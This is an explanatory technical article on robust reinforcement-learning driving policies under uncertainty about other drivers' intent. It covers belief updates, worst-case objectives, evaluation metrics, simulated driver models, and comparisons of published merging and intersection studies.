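# Robust reinforcement-learning driving policies under uncertain driver intent, and how simulations compare them

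## Why another driver's intent is hard to plan for

Robust reinforcement-learning driving policies are programs that control a car in traffic and are trained, mostly in simulation, to cope when other drivers do something unexpected. A *policy* is a learned rule that maps what the car observes to its next action. A *robust* policy is trained to perform acceptably across a range of possible driver behaviours, including unfavourable ones, while an ordinary policy is trained for the best average performance under one assumed model of how people drive.

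Suppose a car on a slip road has to join a main road before its lane ends, and another vehicle is approaching in the lane it needs. There is room to merge in front only if the other driver slows down. *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving under Uncertainty* (Kamran, 2024) illustrates this scene with a cooperative driver and with an uncooperative one. The merging car's observations at the moment of decision are identical in both cases, but accelerating is safe in the first and may end in a failed merge in the second. A better camera would not help, because the two drivers have not yet acted differently.

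In February 2016 a Google self-driving car in Silicon Valley hit a city bus. The car had predicted that the bus would yield, and its human test driver had assumed the same, the Associated Press (2016) reported from Google's account. The car was about to turn right when it detected sandbags around a storm drain, and it moved left within a wide lane to get past them. According to the German broadcaster DW, it was going 2 mph when its left front fender struck the side of the bus, which was going straight at 15 mph. Google accepted some of the responsibility, saying that there would have been no collision if its car had not moved.

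### Intent, style and sensor noise

*Intent* means what another driver is about to do, such as yield, hold speed or change lane. *Driving style* means a lasting tendency, such as caution or aggression, that shapes many manoeuvres. In *Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior*, Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020) classified 200 published driver models and treated estimating intent, the driver's next high-level move, as a separate task from estimating values for traits such as skill, preference, fatigue and distraction. *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference* (2021) makes the same distinction and notes that hand-made trait labels tend to be noisy and inconsistent because people and cultures define traits differently.

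A driver's style makes some intents more likely but doesn't determine them. A cautious driver usually makes room for a merging car, but sometimes hasn't noticed it. *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes style and intent in one simulation. Each simulated driver has a fixed style, defined by how irregularly the driver follows the car in front and the smallest gap the driver leaves (1.6 m if aggressive, 2.6 m if cautious). The system treats intent separately, forecasting at every step which of five manoeuvres the driver will make next.

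*Learning When To Drive in Uncertain Scenarios* (Tram, 2024), a doctoral thesis on crossing intersections, models sensor noise as a random error on each measured position and speed. More readings reduce that error, but the observation does not include the other driver's intent, because no current sensor measures it. In one of the thesis's examples, cars approach a junction at 12 m/s. A driver who means to give way starts braking at once, but so does a cautious driver who, two seconds later, will go after all. An observer cannot be certain of a full stop until about three seconds after the braking begins, and a car that waits that long to commit may seem timid to its passenger.

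*Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) assumes no sensor noise. The *ego vehicle*, the car that the policy controls, observes the exact positions and speeds of up to four neighbours, and only the other drivers' willingness to make room is hidden. This isolates the problem of inferring that willingness, but it also makes the inference easier than it would be on a road, where a driver lifting off the accelerator and a noisy speed reading can look much alike.

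### The merge as a reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning treats driving as a loop. At each time step the world is in some *state* (where everything is and how fast it is moving), the policy selects an *action*, and the simulator returns the next state and a number called the *reward*. In Bouton and colleagues' merging simulator, a step lasts half a second. The seven actions are small changes in acceleration, plus a hard brake and its release. The reward is +1 for reaching a point 50 m beyond the merge, −1 for a collision, and 0 otherwise.

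The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Bouton and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.95, so a merge that takes 10 seconds (20 steps) is worth $0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$, and one that takes 20 seconds is worth about 0.13. The discount therefore encourages the policy to merge quickly without an explicit reward for speed. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the policy towards the actions that led to higher returns.

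All this assumes that the state holds everything that matters for what happens next, an assumption that defines a *Markov decision process*. Two merges that look alike and end differently break it. The usual repair is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which has seven parts:

$$\langle \mathcal{S},\mathcal{A},\mathcal{O},T,Z,R,\gamma\rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$, $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{O}$ are the sets of possible states, actions and observations. $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$, and $Z(o\mid s',a)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ leads to state $s'$. $R(s,a)$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In Tram's version, the state lists the ego vehicle's position and speed and, for every other car $n$, a position $p_n$, a speed $v_n$ and an intent $\zeta_n$. The observation is the same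 list with noisy readings for the other cars and no intents, so the ego vehicle has to plan without observing what the other drivers intend.

Since the policy cannot read the intent, it can work from a *belief*: a probability for each possible hidden value, which it revises as it watches the driver. If $z$ stands for one driver's intent, Bayes' rule gives the revision:

$$b'(z)=\frac{P(o'\mid o,a,z)\,b(z)}{\sum_{\tilde z}P(o'\mid o,a,\tilde z)\,b(\tilde z)}$$

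$b(z)$ is the old probability of intent $z$ and $b'(z)$ the new one. $P(o'\mid o,a,z)$ is the probability of seeing $o'$ next, given the last observation $o$ and the ego vehicle's action $a$, if the driver's intent is $z$. The denominator sums over all possible intents $\tilde z$ so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the probability that a driver intends to yield is 0.95, and the driver then holds speed for half a second, which a driver who doesn't intend to yield is four times as likely to do. The probability drops to $0.95/(0.95+4\times0.05)\approx0.83$.

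This update treats the intent as fixed while the evidence comes in. Kamran's formulation makes that assumption explicit by drawing the hidden parameters at the start of an episode and holding them constant to the end. But real drivers change their minds, and Brown and colleagues point out that an estimator which carries its belief forward may not easily discard it when a driver's behaviour suddenly changes. Other designs keep no explicit belief and instead give the policy's neural network recent observations from which to infer the intent. Kamran objects that such policies do poorly when used in a place where people drive differently.

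### Average return and worst-case return

A policy that has a belief still needs a goal. Let $J(\pi,z)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the other driver's intent is $z$. One option is to maximise the average:

$$\pi_{\text{avg}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{z}b(z)\,J(\pi,z)$$

The sum weights the return under each intent by its probability $b(z)$, and $\arg\max$ picks the policy with the largest total. A *nominal policy* does this under one assumed model of other drivers and makes no allowance for error in the model. The other option is to maximise the return under the least favourable intent:

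$$\pi_{\text{worst}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{z\in\mathcal{Z}}J(\pi,z)$$

$\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of intents the designer wants to guard against, and $\min$ selects the one under which policy $\pi$ performs worst. The formula no longer includes the belief, so it treats an intent in the set the same whether its probability is one in two or one in a million.

An example with invented payoffs shows how much the two rules can differ. In it, the ego vehicle is at the end of the ramp, and the driver on the main road yields with probability 0.95.

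| Action | Driver yields | Driver does not yield | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 10 | −100 | 4.5 | −100 |
| Wait | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Edge forward and see | 8 | 2 | 7.7 | 2 |

The average is $0.95\times10+0.05\times(-100)=4.5$ for going and $0.95\times8+0.05\times2=7.7$ for edging forward. If the car can only go or wait, it goes under the average rule, because 4.5 is higher than the 4 for waiting, and it collides in one merge out of twenty on average. If it can also edge forward, it does that instead. Under the worst-case rule, the car waits with or without the third option, because the worst outcome is 4 for waiting, −100 for going and 2 for edging forward.

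The average rule looks reckless partly because it had few actions to choose from. The worst-case rule also behaves oddly, giving up 3.7 points on average (7.7 against 4) to avoid an outcome only 2 points worse than waiting. Edging forward is valuable because it lets the car see how the driver reacts, and the payoffs of 8 and 2 already include what the car does next. The full POMDP solution counts the value of this information automatically, since the value of a belief includes the value of the better beliefs that an action may lead to.

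The choice of "go" is also sensitive to small errors in $p$, the probability of yielding. Going has an expected value of $110p-100$, which beats waiting only when $p$ exceeds about 0.945, so "go" is the wrong choice if an estimate of 0.95 is half a percentage point too high. After that half-second of steady speed lowers the belief to 0.83, the expected value of going is about −9. Edging forward has an expected value of $2+6p$ and beats waiting whenever $p$ is above one third, so errors in $p$ matter little to that choice.

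This suggests guarding against errors in the probabilities instead of against the worst intent outright. The objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{q\in\mathcal{U}}\sum_{z}q(z)\,J(\pi,z),\qquad \mathcal{U}=\Big\{q:\tfrac12\sum_z|q(z)-b(z)|\le\varepsilon\Big\}$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is an *uncertainty set*, here every probability distribution $q$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the belief. Cheng and colleagues use a set of this kind inside the value estimates that train their policy. In the merge, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the probability of yielding could be as low as 0.85. Going is then worth −6.5, waiting 4 and edging forward 7.1, and the robust choice is to edge forward. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero recovers the average rule. The choice switches to "wait" only when $\varepsilon$ passes about 0.62, which amounts to saying that the forecast is nearly worthless. (Another compromise, conditional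 value-at-risk, averages over only the worst fraction of outcomes.)

Whether a robust policy behaves sensibly depends on the set of driver behaviours its designer chose. It has no protection against behaviours left out of the set. If the set includes drivers who never make room, the optimal policy in dense enough traffic can be to stay on the ramp.

### What the scores count

Researchers compare policies by running each through many simulated episodes and counting outcomes. The *collision-free rate* is the share of episodes in which the ego vehicle has no collision, whether or not it reaches its goal. The *success rate* is the share in which it reaches its goal without a collision. A *time-out* is an episode that ends because the ego vehicle did not reach its goal in time, often because it waited too long.

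Tram's first agent crossed a single intersection successfully in 96.1% of episodes, collided in 2.8% and timed out in 1.1%. Its collision-free rate, which includes time-outs, was 97.2%. Tram then replaced the controller that turns the policy's decisions into accelerations with one that plans a short speed profile ahead. Collisions fell to 1.2% and success rose to 97.3%, which leaves 1.5% for time-outs. The collision-free rate rose by 1.6 points and the success rate by 1.2, so a small part of the safety gain came from cars that did not cross.

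The extreme case is a car that stays parked at the end of the ramp. If the traffic on the main road stays in its lane, the car's collision-free rate is 100%, but its success rate is zero because every episode times out. When Bouton and colleagues trained a policy directly in dense traffic, it learned to stay still in the merge lane, which, they write, "avoids collisions but fails at achieving the maneuver". It did so because staying still earns 0 and a collision earns −1, while the positive reward comes only after completing a manoeuvre that the policy has to discover by trial and error, with many crashes on the way. They therefore report time-outs, at 50 seconds, alongside collisions. The same logic applies to Google's remark about the bus, since a car that had not moved would have avoided the bus without completing its right turn.

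An *at-fault collision* is one that a benchmark's rules attribute to the ego vehicle, and the rules differ between benchmarks. In *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a simulator that reconstructs real recorded drives, the ego vehicle is at fault unless it is stationary or a faster vehicle hits it from behind. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) also never counts a stationary ego vehicle as at fault, but it counts a side-on contact between moving vehicles against the ego vehicle only if the ego vehicle was changing lanes. The two rules could well give different results for the 2016 crash. Google's car was moving and was not hit from behind, so it would be at fault under AETHER's rule. It might not be under the other rule, because it made contact with the side of the bus while still inside its own lane.

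*Mean performance* is the average return or benchmark score over all episodes. In the merge, "go" has a higher mean than "wait" (4.5 against 4) but a lower collision-free rate (95%). Benchmark scores also depend on how heavily their designers penalize slowness. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes, multiplies the percentage of the route that the car completes by a penalty factor for each infraction. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) lists a factor of 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and, under one of the benchmark's two protocols, 0.70 for every instance of driving too slowly. Under that protocol, a car that finishes the route with two slowness penalties scores 49, while one that finishes after hitting a vehicle scores 60. The other protocol measures slowness separately and relaxes the time limit, which raises the score of one driving system, Hydra-NeXt, from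 65.89 to 73.86. Bench2Drive's success rate is also stricter than the usual one, since it counts only routes without any infraction. All these figures come from finite samples of episodes, so a small gap may be due to chance.

### Who drives the other cars

Scores also depend on the *driver condition*, meaning the intent, style or behaviour model of the simulated drivers in a given test. The usual stand-in for a human is the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM), a car-following formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration $\dot v$:

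$$\dot v=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{d^*}{d}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad d^*=d_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $v_0$ the driver's desired speed, $d$ the distance to the vehicle in front and $d^*$ the desired distance. The desired distance consists of a minimum gap $d_0$, a time gap $T$, and a term that grows with the closing speed $\Delta v$. The maximum acceleration is $a$, the comfortable deceleration is $b$, and $\delta$ controls how quickly acceleration fades as the car nears $v_0$. The formula has no term for cars in other lanes, so an IDM driver cannot yield to a merging vehicle unless someone adds a rule for it. Tram's yielding drivers brake as if a stopped object stood at the entrance to the junction. Bouton and colleagues have a cooperative driver follow the merging car as though it were already in front. Distelzweig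 and colleagues call IDM traffic predictable, cooperative and uniform, and warn that a policy trained and tested against it can learn to exploit its regularities.

Learned driver models instead imitate recorded human driving. One of them, SMART, predicts the next half-second of motion for all the vehicles in a scene at once. In tests by Distelzweig and colleagues, it scored 0.74 on a standard measure of realism, compared with 0.67 for IDM and 0.80 for the recorded human driving.

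*Log replay* moves every other vehicle along its recorded path without modelling its driver. The vehicles move as they did under human drivers, but they do not react when the ego vehicle does something the original car did not. Li and colleagues ran four driving systems through the same 656 episodes under replay and under reactive traffic, in which each vehicle keeps to its recorded route but brakes, by the IDM formula, when something blocks it. Replay produced 195 episodes with a collision that was not the ego vehicle's fault, compared with 9 under reactive traffic. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end impacts from recorded cars that could not slow down. At-fault collisions rose from 113 under replay to 139 under reactive traffic, though this change could be due to chance. Counting all collisions under replay would therefore have attributed to the driving systems well over a hundred crashes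 that the recording caused.

Results from simulations with reactive traffic still depend on the chosen density and behaviour of that traffic. When Li and colleagues replaced their reactive traffic with just a few IDM cars, the collision outcome changed in about half of the episodes, compared with 5 or 6% between repeated runs of the same set-up, and one system's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59. The swap changed both the number of cars and how they drove, so these differences give only an upper bound on the effect of the driver model. Li and colleagues also did not test whether their own reactive traffic behaves like real drivers.

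## Inferring how cooperative another driver is: merging and T-junctions

In the 2019 merging study by Bouton and colleagues, main-road drivers follow the IDM formula with one added parameter, a *cooperation level* $c$ between 0 and 1 that the ego vehicle cannot observe. Bouton and colleagues asked how much a policy gains from estimating $c$. Later work on T-junctions and lane changes addressed the same question with different hidden quantities, estimation methods and traffic.

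### When a simulated driver makes room

A driver on the main road compares two times, both worked out at current speeds: $t_{\text{merge}}$, which the merging car needs to reach the merge point, and $t_{\text{main}}$, which the driver needs to get there. The driver makes room if

$$t_{\text{merge}} < c\,t_{\text{main}}$$

A driver with $c=1$ gives way to any car that will reach the merge point first, while a driver with $c=0$ ignores the merging car until it crosses that point. When the driver is 6 seconds from the merge point and the merging car is 4 seconds away, the driver makes room if $c$ is above two thirds. If the merging car is 2 seconds away, $c$ above one third is enough, so the same driver may yield in one merge and not in another. The cooperation level is therefore a driving style, which determines the driver's intent once the positions and speeds are known.

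In the dense test traffic, 10 to 14 cars share a main lane 150 m long and travel at about 5 m/s, sometimes with less than 2 m between them. A car that leaves the end of the lane reappears at the start, so the traffic never thins out. Each driver's $c$ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

For each driver it observes, the ego vehicle keeps a belief $\theta$, the probability that the driver has $c=1$ rather than $c=0$. The simulator also allows values in between, but the updater uses only these two. Every half second, it runs the driver model forward from the last observation once with each value, then applies Bayes' rule according to how well each prediction matches what the driver did. The likelihood under each value is a normal distribution centred on the prediction, with a standard deviation of 1 m for position and 1 m/s for speed. Suppose a driver travelling at 5 m/s brakes at 2 m/s², as the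 $c=1$ model predicts, while the $c=0$ model predicts a steady speed. After half a second, the predictions differ by 1 m/s and 0.25 m, so the observation is 1.7 times as likely under $c=1$, and $\theta$ rises from 0.5 to 0.63. Four such updates, over two seconds, raise it to about 0.89.

The width of the bell curves is an artificial choice, because the simulated drivers follow their formula exactly. Without some assumed noise, a single observation would push the belief to 0 or 1. The updater also uses the same formula that moves the simulated cars, an advantage it wouldn't have with human drivers.

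### Seven policies in the same traffic

Bouton and colleagues trained their policies by *deep Q-learning*, in which a neural network estimates the return of each action and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. The belief-state policy's network received the positions, speeds and values of $\theta$ in both training and testing, so it could learn what to do at a belief of 0.6 as well as at 0 or 1. They began training with 5 to 12 cars and raised the density later, because training in dense traffic from the start had produced a policy that never left the ramp.

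They compared this policy with a standard one that received no information about $c$ and one that received the true value. They also ran four versions of *Monte Carlo tree search*, a planner that spends up to half a second before each move simulating many possible futures. One version knew every driver's $c$, and the other three assumed that every driver had $c=0$, $0.5$ and $1$, respectively. Each of the seven drove 1,000 dense-traffic scenarios.

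| Policy | What it has of $c$ | Collisions | Time to goal | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | nothing | 2% | near the fastest | few |
| Belief-state RL | estimated probability | about 0.6% | near the fastest | few |
| RL with $c$ | true value | about 0.6% | near the fastest | few |
| Tree search | assumes 1 | well above 1% | fastest | more than RL |
| Tree search | assumes 0.5 | well above 1% | in between | more than RL |
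| Tree search | assumes 0 | well above 1% | slowest | most |
| Tree search with $c$ | true value | none | slower than RL | many |

Using the belief cut collisions from about 20 in 1,000 to about 6. That drop is too large to be explained by the random choice of test scenarios, but Bouton and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and a second network trained the same way might have scored differently. Belief-state RL and RL with the true $c$ are indistinguishable at this sample size. The standard policy also did better than one might expect. Bouton and colleagues suggest that its hidden layers learned to partly infer the cooperation level from positions and speeds.

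Only the planners assumed a fixed $c$, so the table shows how much a wrong assumption hurts tree search, but not how much it hurts reinforcement learning. The planner that assumed nobody cooperates was slow, as expected, but it also crashed often, possibly because a driver who brakes to make room departs from that planner's forecast just as much as an uncooperative driver departs from the optimistic planner's forecast. The planner with the true $c$ and an exact model of the traffic had no collisions but many time-outs.

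In a follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior*, Kruse, Yel and colleagues (2022) used the same driver formula but estimated $c$ with a *particle filter*, which keeps many guesses at $c$, predicts the driver's motion from each and resamples the guesses in favour of those that predicted well. They gave the estimate to an online planner instead of a trained policy, ran 500 trials per strategy, half with a fully cooperative driver behind the merging car and half with a fully uncooperative one, and counted abrupt braking to avoid a crash. Against uncooperative drivers, assuming $c=1$ led to hard braking in 65.2% of trials, while neither estimating $c$ nor assuming $c=0$ throughout led to any. The planner that assumed $c=0$ wasn't slow either, because it sped up to take the gap ahead of the other car. In Bouton and colleagues' packed lane there was often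 no such gap, and assuming that nobody would yield produced the most time-outs. The value of inference therefore depends a good deal on whether the ego vehicle can manage without anybody's cooperation.

### A driver's trait as two numbers

The next studies moved to a T-junction without signals, where the ego vehicle turns out of a side road, across one lane and into the other. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2020) made each driver conservative or aggressive with equal probability. Conservative drivers yield when the ego vehicle moves into their path, and aggressive ones ignore it. The clue to a driver's type is the gap to the car in front, which shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.8 of its original size for a conservative driver and between 0.4 and 0.7 for an aggressive one. Because these ranges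 overlap, the best guess from a single gap is right only two times out of three.

Their policy received the drivers' true types during training. A separate network learned to classify drivers by type, using labels from the simulator, and its guesses replaced the true types at test time. The best version succeeded in about 30% of test episodes, averaged over three training runs, compared with about 20% for versions with a weaker combination of networks. In most failures the car kept waiting, because the traffic often left no way to turn without a collision. Claimed improvements of 70% or 140% from type inference are relative to these low starting points.

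A road offers no such labels. Liu, Chang and colleagues, in *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference*, therefore learned the trait from unlabelled trajectories. They recorded about 696,000 of them in a simulated junction with no ego vehicle in it. Each lists, step by step, how far a car has moved and how far it is from the car in front. A *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks, then learned to compress and rebuild them. The encoder reduces a trajectory $\mathbf{x}$ to a point $z$ in two dimensions, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the trajectory from $z$. Training minimises

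$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, from which it samples $z$, and the second term, with a tiny weight $\lambda=5\times10^{-8}$, keeps the points from scattering too far. The decoder receives the same $z$ at every step, so $z$ has to hold what stays constant along the whole trajectory, and in this traffic that is largely the driver's style. An older method trained its encoder to predict only the next action from the current state, and its $z$ mostly captured momentary acceleration. A simple classifier could tell the two driver types apart from $z$ in 98% of cases with the new encoder and 60% with the old one.

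The 98% is partly due to easier traffic than Ma and colleagues used. Conservative drivers now kept gaps of 0.5 to 0.7 m and aimed for 2.4 m/s, while aggressive drivers kept gaps of 0.3 to 0.5 m and aimed for 3 m/s, so the gap ranges no longer overlapped.

Liu and colleagues froze the encoder, then trained the ego policy by reinforcement learning. At regular intervals, the encoder updates $z$ for each car from its recent track, and the policy receives $z$ along with the car's position. They tested the policy on 500 unseen cases in each of three experiments with different shares of conservative drivers. Its success rate was on average 2 percentage points below that of an "oracle" policy given the true driver types, which is about the smallest gap that 500 cases can detect. All the drivers in the tests were IDM drivers of the two types seen in training.

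### Training on true types, testing on inferred ones

Liu and colleagues also reimplemented Ma and colleagues' design in their own simulator. The type classifier was right 96% of the time, and the policy drove well when given the true types, but it drove much worse when given the classifier's predictions. In this *cascading error*, the policy acts on a wrong label as if it were correct because it was trained only with correct labels.

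An accuracy of 96% can understate the risk, because the ego vehicle looks for a conservative driver to pull out in front of. Suppose the classifier errs equally often on both types. If half the drivers are conservative, 4% of those labelled conservative are really aggressive. If only one driver in five is conservative, that share rises to 14%.

The privileged policy also learns too few manoeuvres. In the earlier example of the car at the end of the ramp, a policy trained with the true intent never learns to edge forward, because it does best by going if the other driver will yield and waiting otherwise. If it then receives the label "yields" for a driver who will only probably yield, it goes, and sometimes crashes. A policy trained on the uncertain estimate would have had reason to learn to edge forward.

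In *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation*, Li, Isele and colleagues (2023) found that the policy did best when trained on other drivers' true states and tested on inferred ones, the arrangement that had failed for Liu and colleagues. Their simulated intersection separates style from intent, so a conservative driver intends to yield with probability 0.9 and an aggressive driver with probability 0.1. They compared five ways of joining the inference network to the policy, including one that used inferred states in both training and testing. They argue that true states help the policy find its way to the goal when rewards are rare.

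The two results may be compatible. Liu and colleagues finished training their encoder before they trained the policy. Li, Isele and colleagues trained inference and policy together, so a policy that used inferred states had to learn from poor guesses at the start. True labels could therefore help early in training but hurt later if the policy never trains on wrong ones.

Haklidir (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, tested a related idea on a simulated highway, but with cars dropping out of view rather than drivers' intentions being hidden. A teacher policy that observes everything guided a student that observes a noisy, incomplete scene. With half the cars hidden at any moment, guidance that faded steadily over training gave an average return of 116.5, compared with 105.6 and 96.2 for two constant levels. Each average covers three runs, and single runs with constant guidance ranged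 from 55.6 to 131.1, so the ranking is tentative.

Haklidir had expected a higher score from strengthening the guidance whenever five prediction networks disagreed, but this scored only 89.2. The networks predicted only what the student could observe, so they soon agreed, however much information was missing. Hidden intent could cause the same problem. Networks trained to minimise squared error would all predict the average of a car that yields and a car that doesn't, so they would agree and appear certain even though the driver's intent was unknown.

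### Drivers with randomised rewards

Both T-junction policies learned against drivers that follow a formula. Lee, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Driving Policy Learning with Guided Meta Reinforcement Learning*, replaced some of these drivers with learned ones whose attitude to the ego vehicle varies. Driver $i$ receives the reward

$$R_i=r_i+\beta_i\,r_0$$

where $r_i$ is the driver's own reward for reaching its destination quickly without a crash, $r_0$ is the ego vehicle's reward and $\beta_i$ is a hidden preference. A positive $\beta_i$ makes it worthwhile to let the ego vehicle through, and a negative one makes it worthwhile to block it. One network drives all of these cars and receives $\beta_i$ as an input, a technique that later self-play work calls reward conditioning.

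Training that network directly on the whole range of preferences failed to produce sensible aggressive drivers. Lee and colleagues therefore first trained five *guiding policies*, for $\beta=-1,0,1,2$ and $3$. They then trained the general network, the *meta-policy*, on values drawn uniformly from $-1$ to $3$. When a value was within 0.1 of a guiding policy's, as 20% were, an extra penalty pulled the network's choices towards that policy's.

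The ego vehicle never observes $\beta$. It uses an encoder like that of Liu and colleagues, trained on a larger set of trajectories that includes the learned drivers. Its policy trains in traffic where each driver is equally likely to be an IDM driver or a learned one. Lee and colleagues then tested four ego policies against six driver populations. Some populations were new to the policies because their drivers had been trained with a different algorithm or because $\beta$ ranged from $-3$ to $3$.

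The policy from Liu and colleagues' method, trained only against IDM drivers, did well against them but often collided with learned drivers. Ma and colleagues' method had the most collisions and time-outs, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its use of only two driver classes. Lee and colleagues' own policy handled the unfamiliar populations best. A version of it whose learned drivers had trained without guides did well against the drivers it had met in training but poorly against others, so a varied training population is not enough if its aggressive drivers behave erratically.

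Lee and colleagues do not state how many test episodes they used for these comparisons, so only the large differences deserve much weight. All cars have the same penalty for a collision, so a driver with $\beta=-1$ loses nothing on balance by hitting the ego vehicle, and one with $\beta$ below $-1$ gains. Drivers who gain make up a third of the population with the widest range, where $\beta$ is spread evenly from $-3$ to $3$. Success with this population shows that a policy can cope with hostility it hasn't met before, but few human drivers want a crash.

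### Inferred yielding in lane changes

*Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 study by Wang, Jin and colleagues, estimates a driver's intent at the moment instead of a lasting trait. It uses a small *Bayesian network*, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, to infer whether the car behind in the next lane will yield or pass. The inputs are relative distance, speed and acceleration, and a measure of how far the driver favours others over himself. This measure is an angle, the arctangent of the ego vehicle's progress divided by the other car's over the same time. If both cars cover 3 m, the angle is 45°. If the other car slows and covers 2 m while the ego vehicle still covers 3 m, the angle is 56°.

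So this measure of social attitude is mostly relative speed in another form. The network multiplies the evidence from the four quantities as though they were independent, which means it counts some of that evidence twice and pushes the probability towards 0 or 1. In one of the study's examples, the probability that the other driver will pass stays at 100% until the car has gone by.

Wang and colleagues fitted the network to 36 lane-change conflicts recorded on a US highway. The other driver yielded in 16 and passed in 20. They added the resulting probability to the input of a Q-learning policy and trained it on a simulated three-lane highway with two other vehicles. Over 5,000 test episodes, the policy collided in 7.52% and succeeded in 92.02%. The same algorithm without the yielding probability collided in 16.74% and succeeded in 83.10%, and the best of the other baselines collided in 14.84%.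 Average speed barely changed (26.20 m/s against 26.58 m/s) and very few episodes ended without a collision or a success, so the policy did not reduce collisions by waiting.

The gap between 376 and 837 collisions is too large to be explained by sampling error. However, the test scenario was identical to the training scenario, so it is unclear whether the gain would hold in other traffic. The other cars follow IDM and a companion rule for lane changes called MOBIL, so a model fitted to human conflicts was used to infer the intentions of rule-based cars. Even the better policy crashed about once in 13 attempts, and the reward may be part of the reason. A collision subtracts 1 from a sum in which lane position and speed can together add 2. A fast car in the best-rewarded lane therefore still earns a positive reward in the step in which it crashes, and the main deterrent is the loss of later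 rewards.

In *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give their policy predicted paths for the car ahead instead of a yielding probability. A generative network trained on recordings from German motorways proposes paths that depend on how the vehicles interact. In tests that removed parts of the system one at a time, the collision rate was 3.4% for plain reinforcement learning, 2.6% with a learned prior over lane changes and 0.1% with the predicted paths added as well. When a car ahead braked suddenly to a halt, the full system collided in 1.0% of episodes and two earlier methods in about 24%.

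Here too, the traffic follows IDM and MOBIL, with parameters fitted to the recordings. Because the path predictor starts from an IDM forecast, it has an advantage that it would not have in human traffic. An ego vehicle driven by IDM and MOBIL had no collisions in normal traffic but was slower, at 147 km/h against 159 km/h.

### What still holds from 2019

The belief update has lasted best. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a planner that estimates another car's acceleration from its change in speed, compares it with the acceleration predicted for each candidate value of a hidden parameter, and applies Bayes' rule with a Gaussian likelihood, much as Bouton and colleagues did. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) divides each intent into several ways of carrying it out,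 so yielding may mean slowing gradually or braking late and hard. With a single predicted motion per hypothesis, as in 2019, a driver who brakes late would look uncooperative until the last moment. This second planner also chooses some movements to reveal the other driver's intent, which is a deliberate form of edging forward.

Other tests have also found that planners do better with an estimate of the other driver than without one, although the size of the gain varies widely with the task. In an on-ramp test in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), a planner that infers whether the approaching car will yield had no collisions, against 10% and 25% for two baselines. Each planner drove only 20 runs, so the baselines crashed two and five times. A planner with a true collision rate of 10% would complete 20 runs without a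 crash about one time in eight.

The claim that a belief is as good as knowing $c$ needs the most qualification. The 2019 updater had the exact formula behind every driver's behaviour. Lee and colleagues tested a policy that had learned its traits from IDM traffic. With a two-number trait, it came within 2 points of the oracle among IDM drivers, but it crashed often among drivers that did not follow IDM.

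## Guarding against the worst driver, and the cost in progress

A policy that estimates what other drivers are like will sometimes be wrong, and in Lee and colleagues' tests, policies trained with few kinds of driver were wrong most often. Adversarial training prepares a policy for such mistakes by pairing it with a simulated opponent that learns to make it fail. The policy then learns to leave room for behaviour it would not otherwise predict. But if nothing limits the opponent, the policy tends to become so cautious that the car never proceeds.

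### The driving policy and its opponent

In adversarial training, also called *minimax* training, the driving policy $\pi$ maximises the return while an opponent policy $\sigma$ minimises it:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\;\Big|\;\pi,\sigma\Big]$$

The game is *zero-sum* because the opponent's reward is the negative of the policy's. The earlier worst-case rule for the merge took the minimum over a fixed list of intents, whereas here the opponent chooses a new action at every step and can react to the ego vehicle. Training usually alternates between improving the policy for a few updates against a frozen opponent and improving the opponent against a frozen policy.

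Suppose a merging car needs 4 seconds to clear the merge point, and the nearest main-road driver is travelling at 5 m/s. A driver who holds speed covers 20 m in that time, so a gap slightly longer than that is enough. An opponent that can accelerate at 1 m/s² can cover 28 m, and one that can accelerate at 3 m/s² can cover 44 m. Bouton and colleagues' dense traffic had a car every 11 to 15 m. An opponent that minimises the merging car's reward never makes room, so the best policy in that traffic is to stay on the ramp.

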